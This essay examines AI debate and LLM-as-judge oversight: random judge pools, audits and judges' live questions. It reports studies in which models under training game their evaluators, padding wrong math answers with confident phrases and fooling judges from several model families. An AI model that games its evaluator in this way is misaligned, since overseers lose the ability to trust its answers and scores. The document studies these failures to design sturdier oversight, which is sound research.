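Drawing one judge at random from a pool takes no more judging than using the same judge every time, which makes it attractive for training, where a debater may go through hundreds of thousands of debates. But a debater in training becomes more likely to repeat whatever has earned a high reward on average, rather than reasoning about the next judge. A trick's average reward is the share of the pool that falls for it, so training favours the tricks that work on the most judges, whether or not the debater ever learns who judged.

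Alice can't tailor her argument to the judge if she doesn't know which judge she will face. In the three-judge game, her best single trick then wins only a third of the time, so training will steer her towards honesty if an honest argument wins more often than that.

Debaters who don't know which judge they will get thus learn to persuade the average judge. Drawing one judge at random gives them the same average reward as averaging the whole pool's scores, but with more noise. In the same way, a lottery verdict matches a graded score on average. We can therefore learn about random judging from experiments that averaged the judges' scores instead.

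One such experiment is in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). A language model learned to solve school mathematics problems, and its reward was the evaluator's confidence that the solution was correct. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy first rose and then collapsed while the reward kept growing. The solutions filled up with phrases declaring that the answer was the only logical conclusion. The researchers then averaged the scores of four evaluators from different model families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way, because the model found formulas that most of the evaluators accepted. Had they drawn one of the four for each solution instead, every solution would have earned the same reward on average. (Some training methods rescale rewards within each batch, so the extra noise could still have changed the course of training.)

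Tricks can carry over to judges that played no part in the model's training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a Qwen model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, in a format that left it little room to reason. Its approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% were correct both before and after training. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers, with Llama's rate rising from 48% to 57% and Gemma's from 76% to 92%. A panel that accepted an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all agreed accepted 55% of the wrong ones, compared with 44% before training. Training directly against the panel did not solve the problem either.

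Having the judge work out and state its own answer before using the one it was judging did help. Its acceptance of wrong answers fell from 72% to 1.2%. This remedy is of limited use for debate, whose purpose is to settle questions that the judge cannot answer alone. Under Zhou's bound, the guarantee on wrong answers is only as good as the judge's ability to solve the same problems.

These results agree with older ones. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that combining several reward models (networks trained to predict human ratings) slowed this kind of exploitation in work from 2023 and 2024 but did not prevent it.

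A pool also has a drawback if its members differ in quality. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models against one fixed judge at a time and measured the share of wrong answers that the judge at first rejected but later accepted. For three judges from different model families, each with seven or eight billion parameters, the share levelled off at 37%, 67% and 85%. The average is 63%, so drawing at random from these three gives up much of the protection offered by the best. This figure is only a rough guide, because a model trained against the whole pool might fool each judge less often than a model trained against that judge alone. A pool is worth having if its members are about equally good and have different weaknesses.

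*AgentTune* (2026), a system for training AI agents, can randomly choose the wording of the judge's instructions for each call, so that a model in training cannot adapt to one fixed wording. This should work against tricks that depend on the wording, such as echoing a phrase from the instructions, but is unlikely to stop a model from exploiting a habit that the judge shows under every wording.

No published experiment appears to isolate what a judge gains from being unpredictable. Studies of panels change the number of judges, and studies of repeated sampling keep the judge the same. In the human experiment of Carro and colleagues, the debaters never learned what a judge believed, so they could not be compared with debaters who did.

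A suitable experiment would draw one judge from a fixed pool for each debate and train two sets of debaters. One set would learn the judge's identity before speaking, and the other would learn it only after the debate. The difference in how often false claims win would measure the value of secrecy. Training a third set on the average score of the whole pool would show how much the noise from drawing a single judge matters.

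### Auditing a random share of debates

An alternative to varying the usual judge is a random audit, in which an expert with plenty of time, or a test that gives the true answer, decides a small share of the debates. As with spot checks on a single argument, the debaters must not be able to tell which debates will be audited. If the expert only knew medicine, for example, they could tell that the expert would check only medical debates.

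The share of debates that must be audited depends on how much more often lying wins with the usual judge. Suppose that judge accepts a true answer with an honest argument 80% of the time and a false answer with a good trick 95% of the time, and that an audit is always right. If organisers audit a share q of the debates, the trick wins with probability 0.95(1 − q) and honesty wins with probability 0.8(1 − q) + q. Honesty wins more often once q exceeds about 13%. If organisers audited only 1% of debates, lying would still win 94% of the time, compared with 80% for honesty. For honesty to score higher on average, they would have to deduct about 14 points for each lie an audit uncovered, where a win is worth one point. Such rare and heavy penalties make training erratic, since most batches of debates would contain none.

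If the usual judge scores a true answer and a false one equally, even very rare audits are enough to favor the true one. This may partly explain a surprisingly strong result in a further experiment from *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, which gave the evaluator the correct answer for a small share of the training problems. At 10%, accuracy stayed stable through long training, and at 1% it declined only slightly. The correct answers appeared only in the evaluator's instructions, so the model could not tell from the problem itself when its answer would be checked against the correct one.

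Checking 1% of debates may not produce the same result. The model solved school mathematics problems without an opponent. It also evaluated its own solutions, so the checked examples may have changed its judging as well as its solutions. Many questions that people hope to settle by debate have no answer sheet, and the best available auditor is a more careful person who may share the ordinary judge's blind spots.

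Random audits are useful even if they never affect the reward, because they measure how often the judge is wrong. If an expert checks 300 debates chosen at random and finds 30 wrong verdicts, the judge's true error rate is probably between 7% and 14%. Auditing only debates in which somebody complained or a panel disagreed would miss the errors that everyone overlooked. The audits have to continue during training, because an earlier error rate may no longer hold once a debater discovers a new way to mislead the judge.

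### Live questions from the judge

A judge can also be unpredictable by asking questions during the debate. The judge chooses these questions to learn something rather than at random, but they may still surprise the debaters.

In an open debate, however, a good Bob raises the same points himself and leaves little for the judge to ask. Unless the judge questions fresh copies of the model, surprise is also less useful against a language model than against a human witness, because a model can immediately invent a consistent false story. A judge's questions may still help even if they are predictable, because only the judge knows what has confused the judge.

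Direct evidence is scarce. In preliminary runs with a Qwen model for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge ask questions between rounds. The questions had no significant effect on accuracy, which they describe as consistent with a 2024 study by Khan and others, so they left them out of the main experiments. Their other results suggest why there was little to gain. Debate helped in three of five pairings of debaters and judge, but nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the pairings where debate didn't help, judges tended to summarise the critic's statements instead of checking them, and more questions might not have fixed that.

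These comparisons measure how much a judge gains by asking questions. To test whether it matters that the debaters don't know the questions beforehand, an experiment would have to give them the questions in advance in half of the debates.

The judge may also ask live questions in consultancy, where a single AI argues for an answer. In 2023, Michael and others found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could quote from a story that the judge could not read. In 2024, Khan and others got similar results with language models as debaters. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, adds that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Kenton and others, also in 2024, found smaller and less consistent gains on tasks where the judge could see all the material.

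In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training debaters against each other raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training a consultant brought no such benefit. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% with debate and fell by 1.3% with consultancy. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, people's accuracy changed little with consultancy, from 51.3% before to 48.8% after.

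A judge who can ask questions but hears no opponent thus tends to do worse than a judge who hears an opponent and asks nothing. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of questioning, because in many of these studies the consultant had to defend a false answer half the time, with no one to contradict it. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a judge's questions could replace an opponent.
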